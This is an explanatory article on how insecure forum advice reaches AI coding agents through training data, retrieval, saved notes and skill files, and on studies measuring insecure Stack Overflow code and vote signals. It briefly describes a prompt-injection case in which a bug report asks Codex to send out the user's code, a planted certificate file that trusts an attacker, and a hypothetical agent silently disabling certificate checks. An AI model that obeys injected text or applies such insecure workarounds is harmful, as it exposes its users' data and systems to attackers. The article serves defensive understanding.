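# How insecure advice from forums spreads to AI agents

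## How forum advice reaches an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that can act on a computer, for example by running commands, editing files or installing software. Many people use agents to write programs and configure systems. An agent that gets stuck can find someone who had the same problem and copy the answer they got, as programmers have done for decades. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that opened in 2008, is the best-known source, but there are many others, including Reddit and software companies' support forums. Much of the advice is good, but some of it leaves a system open to attack, and an agent can apply it in seconds without the person in charge ever seeing the thread.

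### The certificate example

Suppose a company has a small Python program that downloads invoices from a supplier every night. It uses Requests, a popular library for fetching data over the web, and the line that does the work is this:

```python
r = requests.get("https://api.supplier.example/invoices", headers=key)
```

The line fails with a long error message that ends with something like "certificate verify failed: unable to get local issuer certificate".

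The connection is encrypted, but encryption gives little protection if the program is connected to the wrong computer. So the server presents a certificate, a file that ties its name to an encryption key. An organisation called a certificate authority vouches for the certificate by signing it. The program has a list of trusted authorities, and accepts a certificate only if one of them signed it and the name matches the address. According to *TLS Certificate Verification*, from the developers of the download tool curl, the check fails if the server signed its own certificate, if the authority is missing from the list, or if an impostor has answered in the server's place. In this case the cause is harmless. The supplier has started signing certificates with its own authority, which is not on the list that Requests uses. The software company PyXLL gives its customers the same explanation of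 the error. The program still stops, because it cannot distinguish an unfamiliar authority from an impostor.

A forum answer offers a snippet, a short piece of code to copy:

```python
r = requests.get("https://api.supplier.example/invoices", headers=key, verify=False)
```

The download works again because the program has stopped running the check that produced the error, and the certificate is the same as before. According to Requests' *Advanced Usage*, this setting makes the library accept any certificate a server presents, including one that has expired or belongs to another site.

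An attacker can get between the program and the supplier by being on the office wifi or controlling a router along the way. When the program connects, the attacker presents a certificate made five minutes earlier, and the program accepts it. The traffic is still encrypted, but the attacker holds the key. The attacker copies the password that the program sends with each request, passes the request on to the real supplier and relays the reply. The invoices arrive as usual, even if the attacker has changed the bank account number on one of them. This is a man-in-the-middle attack, and MITRE's standard catalogue of software weaknesses lists the flaw that permits it as *CWE-295*. One real case in that entry is a router that fetched its updates with curl's version of the same switch, `-k`, so an attacker could send it malicious firmware.

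The safe fix is nearly as short. Someone obtains the certificate of the supplier's authority, by some means other than the connection that is failing, and tells the program to trust it:

```python
r = requests.get("https://api.supplier.example/invoices", headers=key, verify="/etc/ssl/supplier-ca.pem")
```

The check is back on and passes, because the right authority is now on the list. (An environment variable, `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE`, does the same for every call, and curl has the option `--cacert`.)

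The maintainers of Requests allow that `verify=False` may be useful for local development or testing, so a forum answer recommending it may have been adequate for someone testing on a laptop. The curl developers advise against disabling certificate checks in general, and most strongly in production, meaning on systems in real use. The trouble starts when the line of code is copied without the condition that it was meant for testing.

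### Routes from a post to a running system

The model may have learned the answer during training, long before the invoices stopped. Companies train models on large collections of text that include forum threads, and a model trained on many examples of `verify=False` following this error can produce it without opening a thread. Someone watching the agent would then see no source, because the agent opened no page.

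A more visible route is retrieval, in which the agent fetches documents during a task and adds them to the model's input. *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, looks up documentation and Stack Overflow answers this way. By default, Codex reads from an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This makes it less likely to encounter a newly planted attack, though OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. Vaughan points out that the index can be out of date, so Codex may miss a recent correction posted under a bad answer.

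Agents retrieve forum advice in response to a question. Some agents also read a discussion feed on a timer, as they do on Moltbook, a discussion site for agents, so they can come across advice before they have a task that calls for it.

Agents also keep files to use later. Some are notes about a project or a user, and others are skills, which are instructions the agent loads for a particular kind of job. If the certificate workaround gets into one of these files, the agent can apply it to a different server next month without searching for anything.

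In the last route, a person applies the advice. An engineer asks an agent why the download fails, the agent reads the thread and reports that setting `verify` to `False` resolves the error, and the engineer makes the change. The engineer may never learn that the original answer was about a test machine. Limiting what the agent may do doesn't help here, because the agent only writes a summary.

Some newer sites, such as Stack Overflow for Agents and Mozilla's cq, let agents exchange answers, and advice posted there can reach an agent by several routes at once. Stack Overflow, for example, wants agents to search its site before they start working on a problem, and it also presents the posts to AI companies as material for further training.

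The routes differ in how long the advice lasts after the task ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts every session with an empty context, so a forum thread retrieved in one session is not in the model's input in the next. Saved files do carry over, according to Anthropic's documentation. Instruction files named CLAUDE.md load at the start of every session, and a team normally shares the project's copy, so one bad line in it reaches every team member's agent. The agent's own notes stay on one machine until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. The agent reads an index of these notes at the start of each session, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and opens the detailed notes when it needs them. Anthropic designed the agent to leave debugging fixes out of its notes, which should exclude the certificate workaround, but the agent saves what a user asks it to remember. Skill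 files also persist, and 10a Labs (2026) points out in *When Agents Talk* that one copied from a Moltbook post into an agent's local skill folder can cause a long-lived compromise.

Advice lasts even longer when a model learns it in training. Deleting the forum post does not change a model that has already learned from it, so the habit stays until the developer retrains or replaces the model. People also remember fixes that worked. An agent that reads a forum feed on a timer keeps nothing unless it saves something, but it reads a new batch of posts each time the timer runs.

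Whichever route the advice takes, the changed line stays in the program and causes no further trouble that would make anyone look at it again. Partly for this reason, the Requests maintainers declined to add a single switch to turn off certificate checks everywhere. They argued that such a switch is easy to forget once set and would affect every tool on the machine that uses the library.

### Insecure, outdated and malicious advice

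The answer in the example is insecure advice: its author meant to help, and following it leaves the system open to attack.

Outdated advice was sound when written but is now wrong or unsafe. In a mild case, "upgrade Requests" was once a reasonable reply to someone whose list of trusted authorities was too old, because before version 2.16 the library carried its own list and updated it only with each release. The list now comes from a separate package, certifi, so upgrading Requests alone may not update it. A reader who follows the old reply may get the same error and move on to the next answer, which may be `verify=False`. Other outdated answers do direct harm, for example by recommending an encryption method that researchers have since broken.

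Malicious advice is meant to harm whoever follows it. In the invoice thread, it could look much like the safe fix. An attacker posts a certificate file and tells readers to point `verify` at it. The file contains the supplier's genuine authority, so the download works, but it also contains an authority that belongs to the attacker. The attacker can then sign certificates that the program will accept.

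This differs from prompt injection, the attack on agents that gets the most attention. In a prompt injection, someone places text in a document, and the agent reads it as a command instead of as information. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an example from OpenAI's documentation. A user asks Codex to fix a reported bug, and the report includes a request to run a script that sends the user's latest code change to an outside server, which the user never wanted. The same documentation lists the "inclusion of malware or vulnerabilities" separately from prompt injection. The separation makes sense because the certificate answer gives the user the working download they wanted and contains no command to the agent that a filter could spot.

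OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that filters that sort incoming text into attacks and ordinary content usually miss well-developed attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Even simple bad advice is this hard to detect, and insecure or outdated advice doesn't contain a lie at all. OpenAI prefers to limit what a misled agent can do, for instance by asking the user before the agent sends private information to a third party. That would help against the script in the bug report, but it would do little about `verify=False`, because the agent is editing a file it has permission to edit, for the purpose its user gave it.

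### Upvotes, accepted answers and reputation

Forums have ways to sort good advice from bad, and an agent can read the results. On Stack Overflow, a post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Stack Overflow tells users that upvotes are for posts that are useful and well researched, and downvotes are for posts that are wrong, badly researched or unclear.

The accepted answer is the one that the asker has marked with a green tick as solving the problem. Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?* explains that acceptance means only that the answer worked for that person, who may leave the mark in place when a better answer comes along. Microsoft gives the same caution about accepted answers on its own question site. Stack Overflow's *Ok, Now Define Answered* (2008) says that some askers cannot recognise the best answer to their own question, and that other users'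 votes were meant to make up for this. At the time, the site put the accepted answer at the top of the page and the highest-voted answer directly beneath. Most sites in the same network still pin the accepted answer to the top, but Stack Overflow has stopped, according to the FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, the network's site for discussing itself. An agent that reads only the first answer can therefore get the asker's choice on one site and the voters' choice on another.

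Stack Overflow gives each author a reputation score, which rises by 10 points when one of their questions or answers is upvoted and by 15 when an answer is accepted. Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?* calls the total a "rough measurement" of how much the community trusts someone. The total doesn't show which subjects the points came from, so an author answering a question about certificates may have earned thousands of them for help with date formats.

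None of these signals specifically measures security. The person who asked about the failing download can see that the error is gone, as can anyone who tries the line and comes back to vote. They would notice the security hole only if they understood certificates or were attacked.

### Filtering, citation and verification

Filtering means choosing which advice an agent sees or ranks first, by source, votes, reputation or content. OpenAI filters by source when its own staff use Codex. *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that allows expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This kind of filter would help very little in the invoice case, because Vaughan's sample list of permitted sites includes stackoverflow.com, which admits the bad answer together with any good one below it. Ranking by score or reputation helps only to the extent that voters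 noticed the flaw. A content filter could drop every page that contains `verify=False`, but such a crude rule would also hide the Requests manual's warning about it. Filtering what an agent reads also can't change what the model learned in training.

Citation means recording and showing where a piece of advice came from. Here the agent would leave a comment beside the changed line with the address and date of the answer. The comment wouldn't block the change, but it would let a reviewer open the thread, read the objections under the answer and see that the question was about a test machine. If someone later corrected the answer, the company could search its code for every place that relied on it. The source is easily lost when an agent saves advice in its notes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stamps many of its notes with the time of writing, and it deletes old session transcripts after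 a set period but keeps the notes, so a note can outlast the record of the conversation it came from. The agent can't cite advice from training this way, because that advice has no address to record.

Verification means testing advice, or what it produces, before relying on it, and the result depends on the test. A functional check tests whether the code or setting does the task, so a program that fetches invoices passes if the invoices arrive. A security check tests whether someone can abuse the code or setting. One way is to scan the code for known mistakes. *Request without certificate validation* describes a rule in GitHub's analysis tool CodeQL that flags `verify=False` and the equivalent `verify=0`. Another way is for a tester to intercept the connection between the program and the supplier, present a certificate that no trusted authority has signed, and see whether the program closes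 the connection. MITRE rates man-in-the-middle tools as highly effective at finding this weakness and automated scans of source code as only partly effective.

| Change to the program | Functional check | CodeQL's rule | Staged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify=False` | Passes | Warns | Program accepts the impostor |
| Supplier's authority, from the supplier | Passes | No warning | Program refuses the impostor |
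| Certificate file planted by an attacker | Passes | No warning | Program refuses the impostor |

The functional check gives the same result for all three changes, so an agent that tests its work only by running it has no reason to prefer the safe one. Both security checks detect the insecure answer but miss the planted file, because the tester's certificate lacks the attacker's signature and the program correctly rejects it. To find the extra certificate authority, someone has to compare the file with the one the supplier publishes. They would have a reason to do so if a record showed that the file came from a stranger's post.

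## Insecure Stack Overflow code copied into apps and projects

Programmers copied certificate workarounds from forums long before agents did, and some of those workarounds ended up in phone apps. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) compared code from Stack Overflow with 1.3 million Android apps from Google Play. It reported that 15.4% of the apps contained security-related code from the site, and that 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. The apps date from 2015 and 2016, and a single snippet accounts for most of the matches.

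### Collecting and labelling the snippets

The researchers downloaded all of the roughly 29.5 million Stack Overflow posts made up to March 2016 and kept the 818,572 questions tagged "android", with their 1,165,350 answers. Most of the code in these threads had nothing to do with security, so they counted a snippet as security-related only if it used one of a list of Java and Android libraries for encryption, secure connections, certificates or logins. Forum snippets are fragments, and it is often unclear which library a name refers to (for example, Java and Android each have a component named `Base64`), so the researchers used JavaBaker, a tool that infers the library from the rest of the snippet. About 4,000 snippets met this criterion, of which 3,834 were distinct.

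Nearly two-thirds of these snippets came from questions. People usually post code in a question because it doesn't work, so this code is not advice, though readers can still copy it.

Two reviewers labelled each of the 1,360 distinct snippets from answers secure or insecure, and a third settled disagreements. They labelled code insecure only if it had an obvious fault, such as a broken encryption method, a password written into the program or a certificate check that accepts everything. They counted code as secure if it fell short of good practice but an attacker could not easily exploit it, or if its safety depended on a value that the developer would fill in later. Even under these lenient rules, they labelled 420 snippets (31%) insecure.

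The researchers used these labels to train a classifier for the remaining snippets. They chose a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into two groups. It represents each snippet as a list of numbers, one for every word or symbol in the collection. The number is high if the word is frequent in that snippet and rare in the others. The method then finds the boundary that separates the secure examples from the insecure ones by the widest margin, allowing a few to fall on the wrong side. It does not analyze what the code does. A snippet that contains `AllowAllHostnameVerifier`, which skips the check that a certificate's name matches the address, is likely to be classified as insecure because other insecure snippets contain the same word.

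In the best of five test rounds, the classifier agreed with the reviewers on 90% of the 272 labelled snippets the researchers had held back. It flagged 72 snippets as insecure, 65 of them correctly, but missed 19 of the 84 that were insecure. It marked 1,161 of the full set of 3,834 snippets as insecure, or 30%.

### Matching snippets against compiled apps

Google Play distributes apps as compiled instructions for a machine, so the researchers could not search them for the text of a snippet. They collected 1,305,820 free apps between October 2015 and May 2016 and converted both apps and snippets into a common format. They could not convert about 15% of the answer snippets and a third of the question snippets, often because the code had too many errors or the poster had mixed ordinary sentences into it.

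For each method, meaning a named block of code that does one job, the researchers drew a graph linking every instruction to the instructions that use its result. Renaming a variable or reordering independent lines leaves this graph unchanged, so neither hides a copy. Comparing graphs directly would have taken far too long with a million apps. They therefore reduced each graph to a list of counts, recording how many instructions of each kind it had and how many links these had, and compared the lists:

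similarity = (sum of the smaller count in each position) ÷ (sum of the larger count in each position)

If a snippet's counts are 2, 3 and 1 and an app's are 2, 4 and 1, the similarity is 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86, which is below the 0.91 required for a match. Short snippets can have the same graph by chance, so the researchers also required the same method of the app to contain every call to a security library in the snippet and every fixed value, such as a password or the name of an encryption algorithm.

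This procedure could not handle the snippet that turned out to matter most. An Android app that sets its own rules for certificates does so through a component called a TrustManager, which has three methods. The method that checks servers rejects a bad certificate by raising an error. In the insecure version, it is empty:

```java
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) { }
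```

An empty method never raises an error, so the app accepts every certificate, as the invoice program does with `verify=False`. An empty method also has no instructions to draw a graph from, so the researchers matched these methods by name instead and counted an app as containing the snippet if its own TrustManager methods were empty.

### What the scan found

The scan found security-related snippets in 200,672 apps and insecure snippets in 196,403. The table shows the reviewers' labels next to the number of apps that matched. The app counts also cover snippets from questions, and one app can appear in several rows.

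| Purpose of the code | Answer snippets | Insecure answer snippets | Apps with an insecure snippet | Apps with a secure snippet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections | 431 | 277 | 183,268 | 441 |
| Encryption with a shared key | 189 | 159 | 21,239 | 19,452 |
| Random numbers | 30 | 29 | 8,228 | 4,100 |
| Public-key encryption | 59 | 13 | 114 | 698 |
| Hash functions | 392 | 14 | 14 | 4,012 |
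| Digital signatures | 279 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

How secure the code was varied greatly by subject. Almost two-thirds of the answer snippets on encrypted connections were insecure, but hardly any of those on hash functions, which compute a short fingerprint of some data, were.

One insecure snippet, an empty TrustManager, appeared in 180,388 apps. The other insecure snippets appeared in 43,941 apps, many of which also had the empty TrustManager. Excluding the empty TrustManager would reduce the share of apps with insecure snippets from 15% to 3.4%.

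The most common fault in shared-key encryption, found in 18,000 apps, was asking for the encryption method AES without choosing a mode, which made the library fall back on one named ECB. ECB turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, so patterns in the data remain visible. Other snippets used a key of all zeros, or a phrase such as "ThisIsSecretEncryptionKey", which anyone who takes the app apart can read. The insecure random-number snippets started the generator from fixed text, which makes its output easier to predict. All of this code can pass a functional check because the data encrypts and decrypts correctly.

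Apps that handle sensitive data were no exception. Fischer and colleagues found insecure snippets in 4,243 finance apps and 2,000 medical apps.

### Votes, views and warnings

The researchers also compared the snippets with the votes and page views of the posts they came from, and noted where a commenter had warned about security.

| Average per post | Secure | Insecure | Insecure, with a warning | Insecure, without a warning |
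|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of questions | 3.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Score of answers | 4.8 | 4.4 | 15.5 | 6.2 |
| Views of questions | 1,467 | 2,254 | 4,081 | 2,812 |
| Views of answers | 4,341 | 8,117 | 16,534 | 10,001 |

Secure answers scored barely higher than insecure ones. Insecure answers average 4.4 overall, which is lower than both the average with a warning and the average without one. That would be impossible if all the columns described the same answers, so the last two columns probably cover a smaller group, perhaps only the snippets that turned up in apps.

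The second comparison ranks the insecure snippets by the number of apps that contained them, and sets the top quarter against the bottom quarter.

| Average per post | Snippets in the most apps | Snippets in the fewest apps |
|---|---|---|
| Score of questions | 1.87 | 1.27 |
| Score of answers | 7.21 | 6.37 |
| Views of questions | 2,792 | 1,373 |
| Views of answers | 11,915 | 7,805 |

Snippets with warnings, including the empty TrustManager, appeared in more apps than snippets without them. This is probably because pages with more visitors get more votes and comments, and their code is copied more often. Someone who copies only the code doesn't copy the warnings in the page's comments.

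### Who copied from whom

A match shows only that an app and a post contain similar code. The app's developer may have copied the post, the poster may have taken the code from an app, both may have used the same tutorial, or each may have written the code independently. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge the possibility of a shared source, but they consider Stack Overflow the likely origin because developers rely on it heavily and because snippets with more views appeared in more apps.

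This argument is weakest for the empty TrustManager. Java fixes the names of its three methods, so a developer who disables the certificate check has to write nearly the same code whether or not they have read the post. The paper cites earlier research in which developers had disabled certificate checks for testing and forgotten to re-enable them, which they could have done without help from a forum.

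Snippets from questions appeared in 198,347 apps, and snippets from answers in only 40,786. Some of the people who asked those questions were presumably showing code from an app they were already building, so it is also doubtful that all the matching code was copied from Stack Overflow.

Public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, offer better evidence because anyone can inspect their source code and its history. Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, found copies of popular Java snippets there and asked the projects' owners about them. Of the 74 who answered, 43 confirmed that the code came from Stack Overflow, 11 didn't know, and 20 denied it, including 11 who said they had copied the code from somewhere else. In a separate set of 1,379 matches, only 10 were in the project before the post appeared.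 Code older than the post can't have been copied from it, but newer code may have come from a source that the post also used. The snippets were also longer and more distinctive than an empty method, so the results are weak evidence about the TrustManager.

### How often copied code credits its source

The licence on Stack Overflow posts requires anyone who republishes the code to credit the source, so programmers have a legal as well as a practical reason to cite it. Baltes and Diehl searched Java files on GitHub in three ways to measure how often programmers give this credit.

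| Search | Files or matches with a copy | With a link to Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most-cited Java answers, in all public Java files in the dataset | 4,198 | 402 (9.6%) |
| 222 snippets, in 2,313 popular projects | 297 | 70 (24%) |
| 29,370 snippets, exact copies only, in 64,281 projects | 1,369 | 104 (7.6%) |

For the ten most-cited answers, they also calculated an upper limit of 23.2% on the share of copies with a link, by counting every file that linked to the same thread, even if its author meant a different answer. They concluded that at most a quarter of copies include a link. The searches mainly found copies nearly identical to the post. In a sample of files that credited an answer, most programmers had adapted the code, so the rate could differ for heavily altered copies.

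Programmers' own accounts are more flattering. In a survey of 122 people, 40% said they had added a comment with a link the last time they copied a snippet, and 49% admitted giving no credit. In a second survey, two-thirds didn't know that the licence requires credit.

The links that do exist are often imprecise. In the first search, about three-quarters pointed to a whole question thread instead of a particular answer. Someone who follows such a link years later has to work out which answer the code came from before they can see whether anyone has corrected it.

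### Corrections that don't reach the copies

Suppose the company in the invoice example copied `verify=False` in March, and in June the answer's author replaces it with the safe fix after a commenter objects. Later visitors see the safe version, but the company's program still has the March version. Stack Overflow can't alert the company because it doesn't know where the code was copied, and a reviewer can't easily find the thread unless the program links to it.

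A scanner such as CodeQL could find this fault without a link, but a link is more useful when nobody recognised the problem at the time of copying. For example, a user posted code for processing XML, a common text format for data, in August 2009 and edited it in February 2011. The edited version went into Lucene-Solr, a widely used search program, in January 2012. Nearly ten years after the edit, a commenter warned that an attacker could use the code to extract confidential data, and a corrected answer followed in March 2021. The old code was still in Lucene-Solr when Jallow, Schilling and colleagues examined it for *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution on Open-Source Software Security* (2024).

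The researchers examined 11,479 popular GitHub projects for copies of 1.5 million snippets in Java, C, Python and JavaScript. Each snippet had at least ten lines, and users had edited it at least once. Much of the code matched several posts, so the researchers used rules to pick the most likely source. They preferred a post that the project linked to, ruled out posts newer than the copy, and then favoured closer matches, answers over questions, and posts with higher scores. To test the other rules, they ignored the links in 315 pieces of code that linked to their source, and those rules picked the right post for 304 of them.

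Of the 2,824 projects with a match, 2,109 had a version that Stack Overflow users had since replaced. The researchers found no sign that any project had updated its copy. Most of the missed edits were harmless, but 43 projects lacked a fix for a security weakness or another bug. This is probably an undercount, because the researchers could recognise a fix only if someone had described it in a comment or an edit note. The ten-line minimum also excludes one-line changes such as `verify=False`.

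Checking a post only when copying its code is not enough, because security warnings can appear later. In 29 cases where the researchers could reconstruct the order of events, the first security comment came almost four years after the post, on average. In 17 of them, the code had already been in the project for an average of 1,060 days when the comment appeared. In the other 12, the comment had been on the page for a median of 224 days when someone added the flawed code, so reading the comments could have prevented the mistake.

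Thirteen of the 43 projects had linked to Stack Overflow and still missed the fix, presumably because nobody went back to check the answer. After Jallow and colleagues told the maintainers directly what they had found, 33 projects fixed the code. On the German science news service idw, Jallow advises programmers to track the snippets they use and check them for updates themselves, because no tool yet does this automatically. An agent could reopen every cited answer once a month, but only if someone had recorded the links.

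### The 2025 replication

The results of studies that count Stack Overflow posts change as the posts change. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, revisited six earlier studies of code on the site, and four gave substantially different results with data from June 2022.

| Subject of the study | Original data | Original finding | Finding on the 2022 data |
|---|---|---|---|
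| Flaws in C and C++ snippets | 2018 | 41.8% of flawed snippets with three or more edits had improved | 7.4% |
| A tool that detects insecure C, C++ and Android posts | 2020 | 91% of its detections were correct | 11% |
| Insecure Python answers | 2018 | 18.1% of questions had at least one | 4.9% |
| Rule violations in JavaScript snippets | 2018 | Every snippet had at least one | Nine snippets had none |

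Not all of these differences come from changes on Stack Overflow. For the C and C++ study, Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of the flaw scanner, which may explain some of the change. They also had to repair bugs in the detection tool, which flagged 26,550 posts even on the original data, compared with the 12,458 its developers had reported. The JavaScript result changed only on a technicality, and most of the violations concern style. The Python study offers the clearest comparison, because Jallow and Bugiel's program reproduced the original numbers on the old data before they ran it on the new. The proportion of questions with an insecure answer was lower in the new data, so newer data doesn't always make the site look worse.

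The remaining two studies were the 2017 paper and a follow-up by Fischer and colleagues on steering programmers towards safer snippets. Jallow and Bugiel could not repeat either in full because the classifiers were not public, JavaBaker no longer worked, and they could not install the tool that filled in missing parts of snippets. They did have the 4,019 labelled snippets from 2017 and found 2,370 of them on Stack Overflow. Of these, 687 were labelled insecure, and users fixed nine of those between March 2016 and September 2023.

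That result covers only old posts. Users had added 24,767 answers on related topics since 2016, and without the classifier nobody could tell what proportion was insecure. Jallow and Bugiel think the total number of insecure snippets has probably grown, assuming new posts are about as bad as old ones. They also kept the original definition of insecure, under which old versions of the protocol for encrypted connections could still count as secure, so a post that had become unsafe only through age would not show up as a change.

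Jallow and Bugiel did not scan any apps, so there is no newer version of the 15.4% figure. It describes free Android apps from 2015 and 2016, and anyone who cites it should give those dates and mention that one empty certificate check accounts for most of the insecure matches. Jallow and Bugiel recommend that researchers measure Stack Overflow repeatedly over time, so that readers can tell whether a problem persists. The finding about old posts is the 2017 result most relevant to agents, because an agent that opened one of those threads in 2023 would nearly always have found the same insecure code that programmers found in 2016.

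## What votes and accepted answers reveal about security

Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, tested whether safe answers on Stack Overflow earn more votes and are accepted more often. If they did, an agent could avoid much insecure advice by ranking answers by votes and acceptance. Of the 1,429 answers about Java security in the study, 45% were insecure, as were 45% of the accepted answers.

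### How the researchers chose and labelled the answers

The researchers took Stack Overflow posts from 2008 to 2017 and kept answers to questions with any of 93 tags, such as "java", "ssl" and "certificate". They then used JavaBaker to pick out code that called a security library, which left 25,855 snippets from 23,224 answers. That was too many to read, so they ran CCFinder, which finds near-identical code, and kept only the 8,690 snippets with at least one near-copy elsewhere in the collection.

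They reviewed all of these manually. They labelled a snippet insecure if it broke any rule on a list based on Fischer and colleagues' criteria, and secure if it used a security library without breaking a rule. Nearly two-thirds of the snippets were unrelated to security. An answer counted as insecure if it contained at least one insecure snippet. This gave 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

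The 45% figure is not an estimate for all security answers on the site, because every answer in the sample contains code that people posted more than once. The sampled answers had more views than the ones left out, so readers find them more often.

Under the rules, old answers also count as insecure if they fail later standards. Of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009, four used TLS 1.0, a version of the protocol for encrypted connections. This advice became outdated when researchers published a serious attack on TLS 1.0 in 2011, so someone voting in 2009 had no reason to mark it down.

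### Accepted answers

Askers had accepted 536 of the answers.

| | Secure | Insecure | Total | Share insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 297 | 239 | 536 | 44.6% |
| Not accepted | 488 | 405 | 893 | 45.4% |
| All answers | 785 | 644 | 1,429 | 45.1% |

An agent that used 1,000 answers like these without checking which were accepted would use about 451 insecure ones, compared with about 446 if all 1,000 were accepted answers.

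A likelihood ratio expresses the same result as one number. It compares how often insecure answers have the tick with how often secure answers have it:

likelihood ratio = (239 ÷ 644) ÷ (297 ÷ 785) = 0.371 ÷ 0.378 = 0.98

A ratio of 1 means that the tick carries no information about security, and a ratio well below 1 would make the tick a sign of safety. Multiplying the ratio by the odds that an answer is insecure gives the odds that an accepted answer is insecure. The odds before considering the tick are 644 to 785, or 0.82. Multiplying by 0.98 gives 0.80, which means that 44.6% of accepted answers are insecure, as the table shows. If askers accepted insecure answers only a tenth as often as secure ones, the ratio would be 0.1, and about 8% of accepted answers would be insecure.

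The small remaining difference could be due to chance. With this many answers, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.86 to 1.12, so the tick might slightly lower or raise the risk.

The counts pool answers from many threads, so they don't show how often askers chose the secure answer when a thread had both a secure and an insecure one. An agent reading such a thread faces the same choice.

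### Score, views and reputation

Chen and colleagues made similar comparisons for the other signals. The p-value in the table comes from a test that compares the posts' rank order instead of their averages. It is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups ranked alike, so a low value suggests a real difference.

| Average per post | Secure | Insecure | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
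| Score | 5 | 14 | 0.97 |
| Comments | 2 | 3 | 0.02 |
| Views of the thread | 18,713 | 36,580 | 0.0015 |
| Users who bookmarked the question | 8 | 15 | 0.09 |
| Author's reputation | 18,654 | 14,678 | 0.02 |

(The paper's abstract gives the views of insecure posts as 36,508, apparently with two digits swapped.)

Insecure answers scored almost three times as high as secure ones on average, and the paper concludes that they received higher scores. But a rank test found no significant difference (p = 0.97). A few insecure answers with very high scores can raise the average without affecting the typical answer. The results therefore show only that votes don't separate insecure code from secure code, not that voters generally prefer insecure code. The few very popular insecure answers still matter because many more people and agents read them.

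Insecure answers were popular partly because they were slightly older on average, which gave them more time to collect votes. Some of those votes came before anyone knew about the weakness. One asker in 2011 wanted a fast and simple way to encrypt text and accepted an answer that used DES, an old encryption method. Several commenters later pointed out that DES was insecure, and someone posted a secure answer in 2013.

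The differences in views and reputation between secure and insecure answers are probably real but too small to be of much use. If you pick one secure and one insecure answer at random, the secure answer's author will have the higher reputation about 53 or 54 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference.

Very high reputation is a better signal of security than the accepted-answer tick. Stack Overflow calls users with at least 20,000 points trusted users and lets them edit other people's posts. Chen and colleagues found that 71 of the 208 answers these users wrote were insecure, or 34%, compared with 47% of everyone else's. (The paper's introduction reports 26 of 72, or 36%, and doesn't explain the different count.) They treat this result as evidence that reputation fails, and a third is certainly too many to trust these users' answers blindly.

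The table compares both with a signal that has nothing to do with voting, namely whether the answer is about encrypted connections.

| Signal | Insecure answers with it | Secure answers with it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 37.1% | 37.8% | 0.98 |
| Trusted author | 11.0% | 17.5% | 0.63 |
| About encrypted connections | 55.1% | 19.1% | 2.9 |

An agent would learn far more about an answer's security from noticing that the question is about certificates than from seeing that the asker accepted the answer. If trusted authors answer fewer questions on riskier subjects, that may also partly explain why their answers appear more secure. Among answers about encrypted connections, people who posted insecure code had a slightly higher average reputation than those who posted secure code, although the difference could be due to chance.

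### The same code in several answers

In the sample, groups of near-identical insecure code had 3.8 copies on average, compared with 3.0 for secure code. The difference is small, but it gives an agent no reason to trust code more when it appears often. An agent that finds the same code in four answers may still take this as a sign that four people agree.

One person may have posted several of the copies. Chen and colleagues found 109 users who had posted the same code in more than one answer, 49 of whom had repeated insecure code. One Android expert with 17,700 points had posted nine insecure snippets, of which seven used an outdated version of TLS and two accepted every certificate. The researchers found no sign that this person meant harm, and reusing code is a quick way to earn reputation points.

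Some groups contained both secure and insecure versions of the same code. In all ten that the researchers examined closely, the versions differed in a value passed to the security library. One user, with 27,700 points, had answered one question with code that used ECB, an encryption mode that leaves patterns visible, and another with nearly the same code in a safer mode. Each asker had requested the mode they were given, and the user didn't mention that ECB was weak. A scanner can check for a value like this even when the answers otherwise look alike.

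### Why askers accept insecure settings

As in the invoice example, a program sometimes stops because a security feature is working as intended, and the quickest fix is to turn that feature off.

In *Secure Coding Practices in Java*, Meng, Nagy and colleagues (2017) found several cases of this in 497 Stack Overflow questions from 2008 to 2016, all with accepted answers. More than half of the questions concerned Spring Security, a popular framework that handles logins and permissions for Java web applications and protects them against cross-site request forgery (CSRF).

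Suppose a customer logs in to a bank and then opens a malicious page in another tab. The page makes the browser send the bank a request to transfer money, and the browser automatically attaches the cookie that proves the customer is logged in. The bank can't tell this request from a real one. Spring Security prevents the attack by putting a secret random value, called a token, in the bank's pages, where the malicious page can't read it. It rejects any request to change data that arrives without the token.

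This protection is on by default. A developer who has never heard of it may build a form that doesn't send the token, and the application will reject the form. The safe repair is to add the token to the form. The alternative is one line of configuration:

```java
http.csrf().disable();
```

In five of the twelve questions about this feature, the asker's program was failing. All five askers accepted an answer that told them to disable the protection. One reported that this had "solved the issue!!! I have no idea why it was enabled by default". *A UK Case Study on Cybersecurity Education and Accreditation* (2019) discusses these cases and notes that nobody had objected in the comments.

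The line can be safe in a service that browsers never log in to with cookies, because such a service doesn't need the protection. In other services the same line can be dangerous, even though it makes the error go away there too.

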